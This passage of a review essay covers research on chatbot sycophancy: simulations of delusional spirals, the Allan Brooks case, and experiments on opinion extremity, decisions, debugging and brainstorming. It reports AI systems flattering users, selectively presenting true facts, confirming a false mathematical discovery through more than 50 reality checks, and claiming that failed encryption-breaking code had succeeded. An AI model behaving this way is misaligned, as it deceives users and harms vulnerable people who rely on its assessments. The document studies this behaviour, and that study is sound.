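Making the chatbot report only true facts reduced the number of spirals, but they still became more common as sycophancy increased. In the paper's example, a user has doubts about vaccines. One headline that day reports that a study found no link between vaccines and autism, and another reports a child's severe allergic reaction to a flu shot. A sycophantic chatbot can mention the allergic reaction and leave out the study.

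In the model, a chatbot that reports only true facts can still strengthen a false belief if it is always sycophantic. When the user voices the false opinion, at least one of the two facts supports it 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²), and the chatbot reports that one. When the user voices the true opinion, the chatbot reports a fact that supports the falsehood only when both facts do, which happens 16% of the time (0.4²). The more a user leans toward the falsehood, the more often they voice it, and the more true facts they hear in its favour. Once their belief in it passes about 71%, most of what they hear supports it, although most of the available facts do not. Three misleading reports in a row at the start are enough to take an undecided user past that point.

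The other remedy is to warn the user. Chandra and colleagues simulated an informed user who knows how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its replies but not how often it is sycophantic. This user estimates the chatbot's sycophancy and the answer to the question together. Spirals became much rarer, but they were still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot when between 10% and 50% of rounds were sycophantic. Above that range, spirals became less common because the user soon noticed that the chatbot agreed with everything and stopped trusting it. Such a user avoids being misled but learns little and remains nearly undecided.

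A moderately sycophantic chatbot is harder to deal with because some of its reports are informative, so it would be irrational to ignore them all. By bad luck, some users then get a run of misleading reports that looks like honest evidence. Chandra and colleagues compare this to a result in economics in which a prosecutor can raise a judge's conviction rate by being strategic about the evidence, even though the judge knows the strategy. Combining the two remedies, a truthful chatbot and an informed user, did not remove the problem either. Against informed users, the truthful chatbot caused more spirals than the one that made things up, probably because selecting among true facts is harder to detect.

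The effect on informed users is small, however. Probability theory implies that a user who starts undecided and has an accurate model of the chatbot can become 99% sure of a falsehood in at most one conversation in 99, averaged over the levels of sycophancy that the user thought equally likely. For the unwarned user, the rate reached one in two. In this model, the warning therefore prevents most of the false certainty, though Chandra and colleagues point out that even a tiny rate matters when a billion people use chatbots.

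The simulated user, the "ideal" reasoner in the title, also never asks anyone else and starts with a 50% belief, which is high for an outlandish idea. With a starting belief of 1%, the misleading reports would have to outnumber the others by 23 instead of 12.

### A discovery that was not one

Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter near Toronto, spent three weeks in May 2025 convinced that he had found a mathematical formula that could take down the internet. Reporters from The New York Times analysed his chat history of more than 3,000 pages for the article republished as DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*. The episode began on 6 May, after OpenAI had withdrawn its sycophantic GPT-4o update, with Brooks asking ChatGPT to explain pi. When he remarked that current ways of modelling the world seemed too flat, ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful".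 It called his vague idea about time and numbers "revolutionary".

Over 21 days, Brooks spent about 300 hours in the conversation. He wrote 90,000 words and ChatGPT wrote more than a million. When he asked for proof, ChatGPT first wrote real programs to break encryption, made little progress, and then reported success anyway. Brooks didn't have the expertise to notice. The reporters consulted Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, who was not persuaded by the formulas or the programs. He said they mixed the technical meanings of words with looser ones.

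ChatGPT also turned evidence against Brooks's idea into support for it. Brooks says in Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026) that when he objected that he hadn't finished high school, ChatGPT replied that this gave him a unique perspective. When he wrote to security experts and government agencies and almost nobody answered, ChatGPT said this was because his findings were so serious. A friend of 20 years was also drawn in.

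A Stanford psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of Brooks's chat saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features and thought his cannabis use was significant. But Brooks's therapist did not think he was psychotic or clinically delusional. Brooks was one of several people who sued OpenAI in November 2025, and the company called the cases "an incredibly heartbreaking situation".

Brooks's case partly fits the models. He heard a lot of support for one idea, much of it invented, and took it as independent evidence. But he also asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, and each time it told him that the discovery was real. The chatbot in the simulation backs whatever the user said last, so it would have given Brooks reasons for doubt whenever he voiced doubt. A person who asks "is this real?" may be hoping for a yes, so ChatGPT may still have been agreeing with him. Or it may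 have been staying consistent with what it had already written.

Data from other users support the second explanation. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studied the chats of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots and found markers of sycophancy in more than 80% of the chatbots' messages. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) used about 390,000 messages from 19 such users to estimate how much each side's earlier delusional messages raised the odds of further ones. The half-life of a message's influence is the number of turns it takes for that influence to fall by half.

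| Source of influence | Affects | Average effect (log-odds) | Half-life (turns) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot's earlier messages | Chatbot | 1.09 | 2.52 |
| User's earlier messages | User | 0.39 | 2.40 |
| Chatbot's earlier messages | User | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| User's earlier messages | Chatbot | 0.24 | 0.46 |

A user's message had a strong immediate effect on the chatbot, but it wore off quickly. The chatbot's own earlier messages had the largest effect overall. Consistent with a feedback loop, a model in which the chatbot also influenced the user fitted the data much better than one in which it only echoed the user.

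These are correlations over time, and Mehta and colleagues point out that an experiment would be unethical because it would require inducing delusions. They used a language model to label the messages, and the human raters who checked its labels agreed with one another only moderately. All 19 people had suffered badly and donated their chats to a study of harm, so the figures can't show how often ordinary conversations about ideas follow this pattern.

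Brooks finally described the discovery to Google's Gemini, which he used at work. Gemini put the chance that it was real at close to 0%, and after a long argument ChatGPT admitted that it was not real. According to DT Next, Gemini could recognise the problem because Brooks gave it the whole story in his first message. The reporters also gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4 short stretches of the original conversation and asked each for the next reply. Whichever stretch they were given, both models responded much as ChatGPT had and confirmed the breakthroughs.

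## Does talking to an AI push people further toward what they already believe?

Randomised experiments can show how agreeable chatbots affect ordinary users, which chat logs from people who came to harm cannot, but the experimental results seem to conflict. In one set of experiments, agreeable chatbots made political opinions more extreme. In another experiment, a chatbot that mostly took the user's side still moved people's choices away from their first leaning. None of the experiments in this section asked people to develop their own ideas, so applying the results to that activity is an inference.

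### Political opinions

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments with 3,285 people. Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*, describes the first, in which 1,083 Americans had a short chat with GPT-4o. The chatbot had no special instructions for one group, instructions to validate each person's view on gun control for a second, and instructions to question that view for a third. A control group talked to it about owning dogs and cats. Everyone rated their support for gun control, and their certainty, before and after the chat.

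*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the sycophantic chatbot raised the extremity of people's attitudes by 2.68 percentage points and their certainty by 4.04. The disagreeable chatbot lowered extremity by 2.28 points compared with the control group. These effects were small, but they followed a single brief conversation.

The researchers had expected GPT-4o to make people more extreme even without instructions, but it did not do so significantly. Readers could easily miss this because the paper's title refers to sycophantic AI in general. The chatbot that did increase extremity was instructed to agree, whereas most people use a default model.

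The second experiment used GPT-5 and switched the topics to abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. The third, with 1,183 people and a choice of GPT-5, Claude and Gemini models, tested two parts of sycophancy separately, the facts a chatbot gives and the validation it offers. Some chatbots gave facts about the topic, while others validated or disagreed without giving facts. When the chatbots gave facts, people who talked to the sycophantic one ended up with more extreme views than people who talked to the disagreeable one. When the chatbots gave no facts, the two groups did not differ in how extreme their views were. Validation affected how much people enjoyed the chat.

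If the same holds for plans, a teacher will enjoy hearing that a coding club is a wonderful idea, but will become more certain of it after hearing four true facts in its favour and none against. People may not notice that the facts are one-sided. Participants rated the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. After talking to a sycophantic chatbot, they also rated themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy.

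### Thirty decisions with and without a chatbot

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, John Conlon and Peter Schwardmann gave 1,510 US adults ten decisions each from a set of 30 that economists often study. Some had a right answer, such as estimating a tax bill, while others depended on taste or values, such as how much to pay for two bags of coffee or how much of $3 to send to a stranger. After reading about a decision, participants said which way they were leaning, then either decided straight away or first chatted with an AI for up to four minutes. The suggested opening message to the AI included this leaning.

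The chatbot ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. Its baseline instructions were to have a friendly conversation, and were meant to make it resemble a consumer product. A "more sycophantic" version had one extra instruction, to help people feel confident in their leaning and their reasons for it.

To measure sycophancy, the researchers listed 201 considerations, each favouring one side of a decision, and had Claude Sonnet 4 mark which ones came up in each conversation. Human assistants checked a sample, and their ratings correlated strongly with the model's. The baseline chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise a consideration that supported the person's leaning than one that opposed it, and it gave 63% more supporting arguments than opposing ones. It also tended to agree with people and flatter them in all 30 tasks.

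The outcome they cared about was the gap between people who started out leaning in opposite directions. Suppose that, without a chat, people who lean toward generosity send the stranger $2.00 on average and people who lean the other way send $0.80. The gap is $1.20. If a chat widens it, the chat has polarised choices, and if it narrows it, the chat has depolarised them. In standard deviations (SD) of the choices people made without a chat:

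change in gap = effect on those leaning up − effect on those leaning down

change in gap = −0.113 − 0.103 ≈ −0.22

People who leaned toward a high number chose a lower one after the baseline chat, and people who leaned toward a low number chose a higher one. Without a chat, the gap between the two groups was about 1.03, so the chat narrowed it by roughly a fifth. In the invented example, the gap would shrink from $1.20 to about $0.95.

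The effect was negative in 25 of the 30 tasks. Polarisation came close to significance in only one task, the bags of coffee (p = 0.054), and one such result in 30 tasks could easily be chance. The effect did not differ significantly between moral and non-moral tasks, or between tasks with and without a right answer.

Of the more sycophantic chatbot's arguments, 77% supported the user's view, up from 62%, and the depolarisation nearly vanished. The gap changed by −0.03, which is not distinguishable from zero. The margin of error rules out a widening of more than about 0.04 SD, so in these tasks even a chatbot instructed to build confidence did not push people noticeably further than they would have gone alone.

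The size of the main effect is uncertain, partly because three of the tasks offered only two options. A person who already leans toward one option can only keep it or switch, so a chat that merely confused people would also narrow the gap. When the researchers replaced the choices in these three tasks with people's certainty about which option was better, the overall effect fell from about 0.21 to 0.13. Confusion can't fully explain the effect, though, because in tasks with a right answer, people's errors were 0.12 SD smaller after the baseline chat than without a chat.

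People also became more certain that they had chosen well, by 0.14 SD in tasks with a right answer and 0.12 SD in the others. The more sycophantic chatbot raised certainty more than the baseline chatbot did and reduced errors less, although the difference in errors was not always significant. This is a milder version of the result in the number-rule experiment, where confirming examples raised confidence in wrong answers.

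The researchers surveyed 249 experts, mostly from economics, psychology and computer science, and very few predicted the main result. Most (84.7%) correctly predicted that the chatbot would be sycophantic, but 82.3% predicted that it would polarise choices. Only six predicted both that it would depolarise choices and that sycophancy would work against this effect.

### Would a different model, or a different user, change the result?

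To check whether the models they had tested were unusually balanced, the researchers sent 60 standard opening messages, one for each leaning in each task, to 54 other models from eight companies. Every model gave more supporting than opposing arguments. About 65% were less sycophantic than the baseline chatbot, and all were less sycophantic than the version with the extra instruction. Sycophancy showed no significant upward trend among models released since 2024.

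This check covers only first replies, and all the messages revealed the leaning in similarly mild ways. Parikh found that how a user reveals a preference makes a large difference, so if a user says their mind is made up, a chatbot may be more one-sided than any of the 54 were here.

Another worry is that people will seek out the chatbots that mislead them most. Conlon and Schwardmann asked participants to rate each chat and say whether they wanted the same chatbot again, and for a few participants the answer determined which one they got. Participants rated the more sycophantic version slightly less useful (by 0.07 on a five-point scale) and slightly less enjoyable (by 0.03). They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, though this difference was only marginally significant. Their preference for GPT-5.2 over GPT-4o was much clearer.

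Rathje and colleagues found that people preferred sycophantic chatbots to ones that argued back. Both findings can be true if people want about as much agreement as default models already provide.

People in the decision experiment wanted AI help for complex tasks and tasks with a right answer, not mainly for tasks where it would polarise them. Those who used AI at least weekly showed more depolarisation than those who used it less.

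### When the user starts with a wrong diagnosis

Most of the 30 decisions took a few minutes and needed little expertise. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) studied something closer to developing a plan, in which each wrong belief leads to more wasted work. They asked 24 undergraduates with basic knowledge of machine learning to repair two faulty models, one that predicted people's income and one that predicted wine quality. Each model had four planted errors, such as badly unbalanced data. The students wrote down their own hypotheses about what was wrong, then had 10 to 15 minutes to fix the model with a chatbot's help.

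Every student used a sycophantic chatbot for one task and a less sycophantic one for the other. For both chatbots, a second AI model used the solutions to identify the student's mistaken beliefs and passed them on to the chatbot. The sycophantic chatbot had instructions to go along with these mistakes, while the other had no further instructions and tended to correct them.

The researchers scored each repaired model on a scale where 0% meant no better than the faulty original and 100% meant as good as the fully fixed version. Students averaged 49.3% with the less sycophantic chatbot and 4.8% with the sycophantic one, a score not statistically distinguishable from 0%. Results varied widely among students, but the difference between the chatbots was significant (p = 0.003).

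The students relied on the two chatbots to a similar degree, but they acted on unhelpful advice in 47.4% of interactions with the sycophantic chatbot and about 3% with the other. With the sycophantic chatbot, this typically happened when a student suggested a wrong cause, the chatbot confirmed it, and the student changed the code accordingly. In a quiz before and after each task, students' confidence shifted less toward the correct statements when they had used the sycophantic chatbot, although the number of statements they got right did not differ significantly.

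Seventeen of the 24 students (71%) noticed no difference between the chatbots, and they rated both equally helpful and reliable. A student who spends ten minutes pursuing the wrong fault cannot know what a franker chatbot would have told them.

The experiment shows how much a chatbot's agreement can hinder a novice, but it probably exaggerates the difference between chatbots in ordinary use. Unlike a default model, the better chatbot had help from something with access to the answers. Nobody worked without a chatbot, so it is unclear whether the sycophantic one was worse than having none. The researchers also steered students toward stating their own theories. In pilot sessions, students who asked open questions such as "tell me what's wrong with the code" revealed little of what they believed, and the two chatbots behaved similarly.

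### Questions that contain their own answer

That detail from the pilot sessions suggests that users play a part too. A model can favour a user's belief only if it has some sign of what that belief is, and people often reveal their beliefs in how they phrase a question. Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, examined this in 21 studies with 9,906 people, covering both search engines and chatbots.

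In one study, people named a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure of, said what they believed about it, and wrote a search term to find out more. Those who thought it healthy tended to write terms about its benefits, and those who thought it unhealthy tended to write terms about its risks (a correlation of 0.34). Only 8% said they were trying to confirm what they believed, and leaving them out hardly changed the result. For topics the researchers chose, such as nuclear energy and bitcoin, the correlations were weaker (0.13 to 0.24), and most search terms were neutral.

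To test the effect of a slanted question, the researchers randomly assigned 774 participants to read ChatGPT's answer to one of two opposite queries, such as "nuclear energy is good" or "nuclear energy is bad". Although the answers acknowledged the other side, the two groups' beliefs about nuclear energy, petrol prices and crime rates ended up about half a standard deviation apart. In an earlier check with Google, people who saw identical results under different search terms did not differ in their beliefs, which ruled out the query itself as the cause.

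The answers came from GPT-3.5, which is now very old, and the experiment compared two fully slanted queries. Most people in the studies wrote neutral queries, so the average effect outside the laboratory must be smaller. Still, the effect doesn't depend on the model flattering the user or the user wanting reassurance. A teacher who asks for "the benefits of coding clubs" will get a list of benefits even from an impartial model. If the teacher then treats the list as an assessment of coding clubs, the result is much the same as if the model had been sycophantic.

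This also suggests that sycophancy isn't always the model's fault. Someone who asks for an idea's benefits may want only those, perhaps for a funding application. But Leung and Urminsky found that broader answers helped people update their beliefs, which suggests that many were open to evidence they hadn't asked for.

### What happens when the AI disagrees

A less agreeable AI would make little difference if people ignored it when it contradicted them. *What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do, using self-diagnosis. Each of 81 people read eight descriptions of symptoms, chose one of three possible diagnoses for each and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. A synthetic voice then recommended either the same diagnosis or a different one, with a short explanation, and the person answered again. The researchers had written the recommendations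 in advance, so the advice did not depend on which diagnosis was right.

| After the recommendation | AI agreed | AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their diagnosis | 1.2% | 45.7% |
| Average change in confidence | +0.96 | −0.09 |
| Estimated time to final choice | 2.6 seconds | 4.7 seconds |

Röthlingshöfer and colleagues interpret the confidence figures as confirmation bias, since agreement raised confidence a lot and disagreement barely lowered it. But the average for disagreement is misleading because it combines two groups. People who kept their diagnosis after being contradicted lost 0.36 points of confidence, while those who switched became slightly more confident in their new diagnosis than they had been in their old one. Almost half of the people who were contradicted gave up their original diagnosis, which is a far bigger change than a one-point shift in confidence. Those who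 kept theirs presumably already had the firmest views, so their small loss of confidence is weak evidence of how contradiction affects everyone else.

When a voice confirmed a diagnosis, people became almost one point more confident in it, whether it was right or wrong, and spent less time deciding. Whether the voice sounded human or robotic made no detectable difference.

These participants had no stake in the imaginary patients. When people's values are involved, disagreement can backfire. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), chatbots gave everyone the same accurate facts but framed them in pacifist or fiscally conservative terms. People whose values clashed with the framing consistently moved away from the chatbot's position. An idea that someone has worked on for months may be closer to a value than to a guess about an imaginary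 patient, though nobody has tested this.

### Agreement and persuasion in the same conversation

A chatbot can flatter people and still persuade them of its own view. *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) studied 616 people in the UK. Three groups talked aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes on whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. In two of these groups the model had instructions to maintain one of these positions, and in the third it had no assigned position. A control group recorded their own views without talking to an AI.

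Opinions moved toward the assigned position in both groups, by 0.96 points on an 11-point scale in the "not far enough" group and 0.38 points in the "too far" group. When no position was assigned, opinions still moved 0.37 points toward "not far enough", and people who initially disagreed with that view moved more. Based on the estimates, two people who began five points apart would have ended about 0.6 points closer together than without the conversation.

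An LLM judge found social sycophancy, meaning that the model protected the user's self-image and avoided real challenge, in 98% of the conversations without an assigned position and 87% of those with one. Sycophantic conversations made people feel that the model agreed with them, left them in a better mood and seemed more persuasive. But sycophancy had no significant association with how far people's opinions moved.

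That last result is weaker than it sounds because only about 40 of the 452 conversations lacked sycophancy, leaving few to compare with the rest. The margin of error allows for an effect of nearly half a point, which is larger than the whole shift in the group with no assigned position. The more relevant test is whether sycophancy moved people further in the direction they already leaned. That estimate was slightly negative and not statistically significant.

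The study suggests another reading of the decision experiment. If a model's responses favor one view, people on both sides may move toward it, which would narrow the gap between them whether or not the view is a good one. In tasks with a right answer, the gain in accuracy shows that the movement was at least partly an improvement, but there is no such check in matters of taste or values. A teacher who gives up on the coding club after a chat has moved away from their earlier view, but possibly by adopting the model's.

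### Why the experiments disagree

Part of the conflict comes from what each experiment used as a comparison.

| Study | Default model, compared with no chat on the topic | Model told to agree, compared with no chat on the topic | Model told to agree, compared with another chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rathje and colleagues | No significant rise in extremity | Higher extremity | Higher extremity than with a disagreeable chatbot, if both gave facts |
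| *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* | Gap narrowed by 0.22 SD | No significant change | Gap about 0.18 SD wider than with the default |
| Bo and colleagues | Not tested | Not tested | Far fewer faults fixed than with a correcting chatbot |
| Frantzi and colleagues | Opinions moved toward the model's view | Not tested | Not tested |

The decision experiment's more sycophantic chatbot left people further apart than its baseline chatbot did. If the experiment had not also included a group without a chat, the paper could fairly have reported the opposite conclusion, that sycophancy polarises choices. Similarly, if both of Iyer's extremity figures are relative to the control group, the two chatbots in the political experiments differed by about five points, and nearly half of that difference came from the disagreeable chatbot making people more moderate. So the evidence that sycophancy makes people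 more extreme than frank advice does is much better than the evidence that asking an AI makes people more extreme than not asking.

The choice of comparison can't explain all the differences in results. A chatbot told to agree made participants' views more extreme than the control group's in the political experiments, but not in the decision experiment.

The difference between default and instructed models explains more of the conflict between the findings. Default models did not make people significantly more extreme or polarised in either set of experiments. The chatbots that did had been instructed to validate users, and other instructions can have the opposite effect. In two experiments with 1,035 US adults, Hruschka and Appel (2026) found that brief chats with a suitably instructed chatbot reduced extreme political views. How closely a chatbot follows its instructions also matters. The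 "more sycophantic" version in the decision experiment still devoted almost a quarter of its arguments to the other side.

A trial with 1,711 people in the UK, reported in *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025), seems to count against this explanation. Participants researched climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. Instructing GPT-4o to support the user's existing beliefs made no difference to how the research affected belief in true and false statements. With or without that instruction, research increased belief in true statements and reduced belief in false ones, as ordinary internet search did in a separate trial.

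But the analysis measured average beliefs, and sycophancy pushes different people in opposite directions. If supporters and opponents of immigration each became more extreme by the same amount, the average would not move. The trial's measure of extremism counted people who switched sides on an issue, so it would have missed people who became more extreme on their own side. The result is good evidence that an agreeable chatbot needn't spread misinformation, but much weaker evidence about polarisation.

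The remaining explanation is that even slanted advice moderates people when it tells them something they didn't know. People in the decision experiment faced an unfamiliar problem and had probably missed some considerations. If 38% of the chatbot's arguments opposed their leaning, some of those were likely to be new to them. Most Americans have already heard the arguments about gun control, so hearing the other side again adds less.

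Several results fit this explanation. In the decision experiment, the share of supporting arguments predicted the effect on choices better than agreement or flattery did. This matches the finding that one-sided facts, not validation, made political views more extreme. People who had misunderstood the task at first also showed more depolarisation than others (0.36 SD against 0.19), although this difference could be due to chance. The students who were debugging models did not know that their theory was wrong, and the sycophantic chatbot did not tell them.

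Whether a topic is new or familiar to people doesn't fully predict whether AI advice will help them or harden their opinions. People's views on feminism, a familiar topic, shifted, perhaps because the model brought up evidence in 73% of the conversations where it had no assigned position. The number rule in Batista and Griffiths' experiment was new to everyone, yet the default model didn't help them, because they needed an example that contradicted their guess and it rarely supplied one. No experiment has varied how much people already know while keeping the chatbot the same, so prior knowledge remains the most plausible of the three explanations but hasn't been tested directly.

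Someone with a half-formed idea resembles both kinds of participant. They have probably overlooked something that even a flattering chatbot would mention, as people facing an unfamiliar decision do, and they may also care about the answer as much as the people discussing politics. Conlon and Schwardmann warn that sycophancy could have stronger effects when a person's identity or ego is involved, and their participants had spent only a minute or two with the positions they gave up.

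## Do the ideas people produce with AI stay closer to their own prior views?

Experiments so far have mostly measured what people believed or decided. Few have looked at whether an AI's agreement also changes the ideas people come up with. The closest studies suggest that people's ideas move toward the AI's suggestions, whether or not those suggestions match what they already thought.

### Brainstorming with an opinionated assistant

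Guo, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2024) tested this most directly in *Exploring the Impact of AI Value Alignment in Collaborative Ideation*. They asked 180 US adults to place themselves on a scale from 0 to 10 on one of three topics: economics (from free markets to equality), automation (from protecting jobs to efficiency) or organisations (from flat to hierarchical). Each person then brainstormed twice, once alone and once with an assistant built on GPT-4. People's values could shape their solutions, though the problems weren't about those values. In the automation group, for example, people designed a better supermarket in one session and a better school in the other.

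Each person was randomly given an assistant instructed to support the high end of the scale ("pro"), support the low end ("con"), or see both sides. The assistant's values might therefore match or oppose the person's own. GPT-4 then scored the final ideas on the same scale.

| Brainstorming partner | Average score of the ideas (0 to 10) |
|---|---|
| "Pro" assistant | 7.49 |
| Neutral assistant | 5.51 |
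| "Con" assistant | 3.65 |
| None | 5.91 |

The ideas followed the assistant's values. Both opinionated assistants made a significant difference compared with working alone, and the neutral one did not.

The results are less clear when people's own values are taken into account. Ideas seemed to move further in the person's direction with an assistant that shared their values, and toward the middle with one that had opposing values, but Guo and colleagues describe both only as trends. The exception was economics, where most people already leaned toward equality and their ideas differed little between the "pro" and "con" assistants. People with strong prior views may be harder to sway, but one subgroup is weak evidence for that.

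Working with any of the assistants made people feel that the idea was less their own. On a five-point scale, ownership averaged 3.87 for people working alone, 2.98 with an opposing assistant, 2.68 with a neutral one and 2.59 with a like-minded one. Ownership ratings did not differ reliably between the three assistants, so there is no sign that a like-minded assistant helps people keep the feeling of ownership. People found the task easier with a neutral assistant (4.31) than with an opposing one (3.73) or alone (3.47). They rated the quality of their ideas about the same in every condition.

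How influenced people felt did not correlate with how much the values in their ideas changed between sessions. That would be worrying if it held up, but the two sessions used different problems, so the measure of change is noisy.

The experiment has other weaknesses. GPT-4 both made the suggestions and scored the results, although three human raters agreed well with its scores on a sample of the economics ideas (a correlation of 0.84). People had no stake in the problems, and some thought five minutes was too short, which may have encouraged them to take whatever the assistant offered. The paper also reports no difference in how people saw the assistant, but the statistics are identical to those for idea quality and include people who had no assistant. This is probably a copying error, which makes that result unreliable.

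### Two pulls on the same idea

Guo and colleagues include the full chat of one participant who was designing a school with a pro-automation assistant. The assistant first suggested automated grading and personalised learning platforms, and the participant objected that this ignored students' individuality. When the participant complained that schools waste time, the assistant suggested AI-based scheduling and then virtual reality, which the participant thought wasn't feasible for low-income public schools. The final design was a half-day school with no lunch or empty periods, automated grading and some online learning. The participant raised the problem of wasted time, but the assistant suggested most of the technology in the design.

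Both the person's prior view and the model's suggestions influence an idea developed with AI. Sycophancy strengthens the influence of the prior view, because the model fits its suggestions to what the person already thinks. But suggestions can influence the idea even when they don't agree with that view. When they happen to match it, both influences lead in the same direction, and it's impossible to tell from the finished idea which was responsible.

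Some simple arithmetic helps to separate them. Suppose that an idea's score is a weighted average:

score with AI = 0.6 × score alone + 0.4 × assistant's position

If the three assistants sit at 10, 5 and 0, and ideas produced alone average 5.91, this gives 7.55, 5.55 and 3.55, very close to the real averages. The formula is only a description, with weights that fit the data and no other support, and it doesn't fit the economics group. But it makes it possible to compare an assistant that has its own position with one that copies the user's:

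| Assistant | Person whose idea would score 7 alone | Person whose idea would score 3 alone |
|---|---|---|
| "Pro" (10) | 8.2 | 5.8 |
| Neutral (5) | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| "Con" (0) | 4.2 | 1.8 |
| Copies the person's position | 7.0 | 3.0 |

In the first row, the idea of the person who leans "pro" becomes more extreme without any flattery, because the assistant's position is a stronger version of the same view. So the amplification that Guo and colleagues saw, if real, could come entirely from the pull toward the model's suggestions. Their experiment did not test sycophancy, because none of their assistants adapted to its user.

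An assistant that copies the user's views leaves the idea where it would have been without AI, but the person misses some moderation that a neutral assistant would have provided. On this account, sycophancy keeps ideas close to people's prior views and makes them more extreme only if the model also exaggerates.

The two pulls also affect a group differently. The two people in the table are 4 points apart when they work alone. Any assistant with a fixed position brings them within 2.4 points of each other, while one that copies each person's view leaves them 4 points apart.

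### How much do people take from the model?

The 40% weight came from one short task, and other experiments suggest that the model's influence varies a lot. In an early experiment, Jakesch and colleagues (2023) had people write about whether social media is good for society while a model suggested text. The suggestions favoured social media for some people and opposed it for others. According to Guo and colleagues' summary, people were more likely to write the view their model's suggestions favoured, and their attitudes shifted in the same direction in a later survey. Jakesch and colleagues called this "latent persuasion", because the model made some opinions easier to express than others. Opinions also moved toward the model's position in the later spoken conversations about feminism, in which GPT-4o argued for an assigned view.

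Suggestions have less influence when people only see them in a list. Kumar, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs*, asked 460 people to think of creative uses for everyday objects, such as a tyre or a bottle. For three rounds, one group saw seven ideas from GPT-4o, another saw seven strategies for finding ideas, and a third had no help. Everyone then did a final round alone.

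GPT-4o's ideas scored 3.25 out of 5 for originality, nearly half a point more than the ideas submitted by the people who saw them. These people could have scored higher by copying the list. They submitted about five ideas per round, which were no more or less original than those of people without help. They may not have recognised the better ideas, or they may have preferred their own.

The strategies had a longer-lasting effect. They didn't make ideas more original during the assisted rounds, and in the final round the people who had seen them produced ideas that were less original and more alike than those of people who had never had help. So a model can influence people's later ideas by showing them a way of thinking, even when they take none of its suggestions.

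In a second experiment, 640 people solved word puzzles, such as finding the word that goes with "shelf", "log" and "worm" (the answer is "book"). People who saw GPT-4o's answers did better than the others while those answers were available. A puzzle answer is easy to check, which may be why people accepted it more readily than a suggestion for using a tyre.

Studies of whether AI makes people's ideas more alike also disagree. In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (2025), Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues showed more than 800 people example ideas from ChatGPT or from earlier participants before they wrote their own. Seeing many AI examples made people's ideas more varied but no more creative. Two studies summarised in *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025) found the opposite effect on variety. In one, people who used AI wrote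 stories that were more creative but more alike. In the other, people who used the image generator Midjourney produced less varied and less original designs than people who used Google Image Search or no tool, and they often copied elements of the images, which is a sign of fixation.

The difference may come from how people used the AI. Participants in Ashkinaze and colleagues' study only saw finished examples, while those in the other two studies worked with a tool on their own piece. These tasks reveal little about whether people stay close to their prior views, because few people have strong opinions on questions such as what to do with an old tyre.

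### Brainstorming in pairs with a model

*Brainstorming with a Generative Language Model* (2025) reports an experiment in which 75 people, nearly all informatics students, brainstormed ways to reduce food waste. Half of them had a button that produced three suggestions from GPT-3.5, which they could add directly to their own list. Everyone then shortlisted their best ideas, and five judges rated these for novelty and value without knowing which condition each came from.

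| Median per person | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas the person came up with | 5 | 4 |
| Total ideas, including suggestions the person accepted | 5 | 7 |
| Categories covered by the total | 3 | 5 |

People working with AI produced slightly fewer ideas of their own, and these were no more or less novel, valuable or wide-ranging than those of people working alone. The combined list of their ideas and the model's was better on every measure. Most of that improvement came from the model's ideas. Those that were shortlisted scored 4.0 for novelty on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.8 for people's own shortlisted ideas.

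However, people were selective. They asked for suggestions 206 times, at three per request, and copied 177 of the resulting 618 or so. The final shortlists contained 59 of the model's ideas. The paper reports this as 21% of all shortlisted ideas, but that total includes ideas from people who had no AI. Among people who could use the model, its share was between 39% and 45%, assuming nobody shortlisted more than the four ideas the instructions allowed. That is similar to the weight that fits Guo and colleagues' results, but the two figures measure different things and the match may be a coincidence.

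Earlier experiments by some of the same researchers had similar results. Memmert and Bittner (2024), in *Human-AI Collaboration for Brainstorming*, found that people with AI covered a much broader range of ideas. Memmert, Mies and Bittner (2024) gave 58 people a brainstorming app, with or without GPT-4. AI support increased originality both for people who had scored high on a creativity test and for those who had scored low, and the low scorers also produced more ideas.

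These results don't suggest that AI keeps people close to their first ideas. But a request for ways to reduce food waste doesn't reveal which solution the person prefers, whereas a teacher who tells a chatbot that they want a coding club gives it much more to agree with. GPT-3.5 did receive the person's list of ideas with each request, so it could have suggested similar ones, but the researchers didn't measure whether it did.

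Who leads the conversation may matter too. *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025) reports an experiment in which people produced better ideas when the model led than in the control condition. When the person led and the model asked questions or made suggestions, people felt more ownership, and their ideas were more varied than when the model led and answered in a single response.

### When the model also chooses

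People use AI to produce ideas and to choose between them. In *Beyond Better Ideas*, Chen, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) studied both stages with 70 one-page research proposals on machine learning and language processing. Student teams wrote the proposals, some collaborating with AI and others only with people, and revised them a week later.

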